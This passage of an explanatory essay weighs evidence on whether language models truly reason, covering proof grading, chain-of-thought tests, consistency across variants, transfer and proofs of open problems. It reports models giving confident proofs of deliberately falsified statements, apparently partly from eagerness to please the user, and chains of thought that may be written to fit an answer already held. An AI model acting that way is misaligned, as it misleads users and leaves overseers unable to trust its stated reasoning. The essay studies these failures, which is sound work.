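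Scores on proofs depend considerably on who marks them. Human reviewers for *Beyond Benchmarks* scored Claude Opus 4.6's USA olympiad proofs at 47.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same proofs at 66.1%. GPT-5.4's total matched the human total exactly. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) finds that smaller models give too many marks to wrong proofs that resemble the correct one, and grade better without a marking scheme.

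Sound proofs of true statements still don't show that a model checks its own arguments. BrokenArXiv, another of MathArena's tests, alters results from recent papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. A model passes if it objects to the statement or admits that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the olympiad, passed only 38% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The failures may be partly due to eagerness to do as the user asks rather than bad logic, but either way the model gives a confident proof of a false statement.

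Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a related weakness with ProofGrid, a set of 15 formal logic tasks in which a program checks every step. Models often wrote proofs containing steps that they rejected as invalid when given those steps in isolation. They evidently could spot these mistakes but did not use that ability while writing proofs.

### Does the written chain produce the answer?

Even when a chain of reasoning is flawless, the model may have written it to fit an answer it already had. For example, the physics questions in Yeadon and colleagues' study come from a published benchmark, so a model could have remembered an answer and then written a sound argument for it.

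Nwadike and colleagues recommend testing this by interfering with the model's chain of thought. A tester could change "84" to "94" in a model's working on the bakery problem and let it continue. If the model depends on its working, it should now answer 35. If it still answers 25, it may not have been using its working, or it may have corrected the error, which would be a sign of good reasoning. The tester has to read what the model writes next to tell which happened.

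The evidence from such tests is mixed. Nwadike and colleagues cite work by Lanham and colleagues in which models often kept their answers when the researchers cut the chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. They also cite a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many such tests are too strict because they require a chain to mention everything that influenced the answer. A chain can omit an influence and still help produce the answer. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how much a chain affects the answer instead of assuming that it does or dismissing chains altogether.

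Simpler evidence comes from testing whether models do better when they write out their reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam. Asking for an explanation raised average accuracy from 55.2% to 62.2%, even though the models already gave one 61% of the time without being asked. This suggests that the written steps help on average, but it can't show which answers depended on them.

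### Consistency across tries and variants

Someone who understands a method should be able to use it repeatedly, including on slightly different problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%.

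Occasional slips are enough to explain a fall of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but 16 in a row only 61% of the time. All five models also reached 100% on a version of the measure that allows retries, so they could generally solve these problems but sometimes failed. A person who gets one sum in thirty wrong can still reason, but that error rate is a problem for a business that needs every sum to be right.

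The exam is a poor guide to reasoning in general for two reasons. First, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions. Second, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a model that misses a wisp of steam will miscount the mugs even if it reasons well.

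Consistency alone does not show that a model understands a problem. In *Wrong and More Confident*, adding a red herring to the economics problems cut accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6% when the researchers did not ask for an explanation. But the models' answers were as stable across five rounds of testing as they were without the red herring, with the models mostly repeating the same wrong answers.

### Transfer to other tasks

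If reasoning is a general ability, a model that has it should do well on tasks that look different but require the same kind of thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, slightly ahead of o3. But on ProofGrid it consistently ranked in the bottom half of 24 models, and on one proof-writing task it scored 6% while o3 scored 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that many benchmarks reward stored knowledge, which is of little use for abstract logic.

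That may be right, but both models scored so close to the maximum on AIME that it could not have shown much difference between them. ProofGrid also requires a model to learn an unfamiliar notation from a short description and use it without mistakes. To allow for this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that tolerates small slips of form and looks for the first real error. They found that leading models often had a good plan for a proof but got the details wrong.

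*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger failure of transfer, on puzzles that require looking at a picture repeatedly. In July 2026, the best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96%. Yet Fable 5 completed the mathematical olympiad. It would be odd to conclude from the puzzles that it can't reason, just as it would be odd to conclude that a blind mathematician can't. But a firm that wanted a model to inspect photographs would learn very little from its olympiad result.

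A model that fails a task very different from those it trained on may lack something other than reasoning, such as visual perception. Success is better evidence of reasoning, provided that a shared format or body of knowledge doesn't explain it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

All these tests use problems that somebody had already solved, so the answers could have leaked. That can't happen with a problem nobody has solved. Kelly and colleagues mention two results on unsolved problems from 2026: progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the proof by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*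 (November 2026).

Nobody could have recalled this proof, because it did not yet exist. A problem listed as open can occasionally have an overlooked solution in print, much as GPT-5.4 Pro found a forgotten preprint that simplified a FrontierMath problem, but that is hardly possible for a question that mathematicians have worked on so hard for so long. The doubt about whether the written chain of reasoning produced the answer is also much weaker here, because the answer is itself a written argument and a program checked every step.

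The model may well have combined known methods, as human mathematicians do, but choosing and combining methods that nobody had made work on the problem is still reasoning under any of the three definitions. The objection about practice is also weak, because a model can't have practised a template for a proof that no one had found.

It is harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Successes also attract more attention than failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra proved only 2 of the 68 Erdős problems on a budget of $300 each, so a solved open problem shows what a system can do at its best, but not how often it will succeed.

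Such a proof shows that an AI system can solve a problem without having seen the answer, but it doesn't validate any model's benchmark score. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 80% of GSM8K with the answers, and a different model's proof of a theorem doesn't make ERNIE's score on that test more trustworthy. Even Claude's own scores on public benchmarks could include remembered answers, since a model that can work out an answer may still have seen it.
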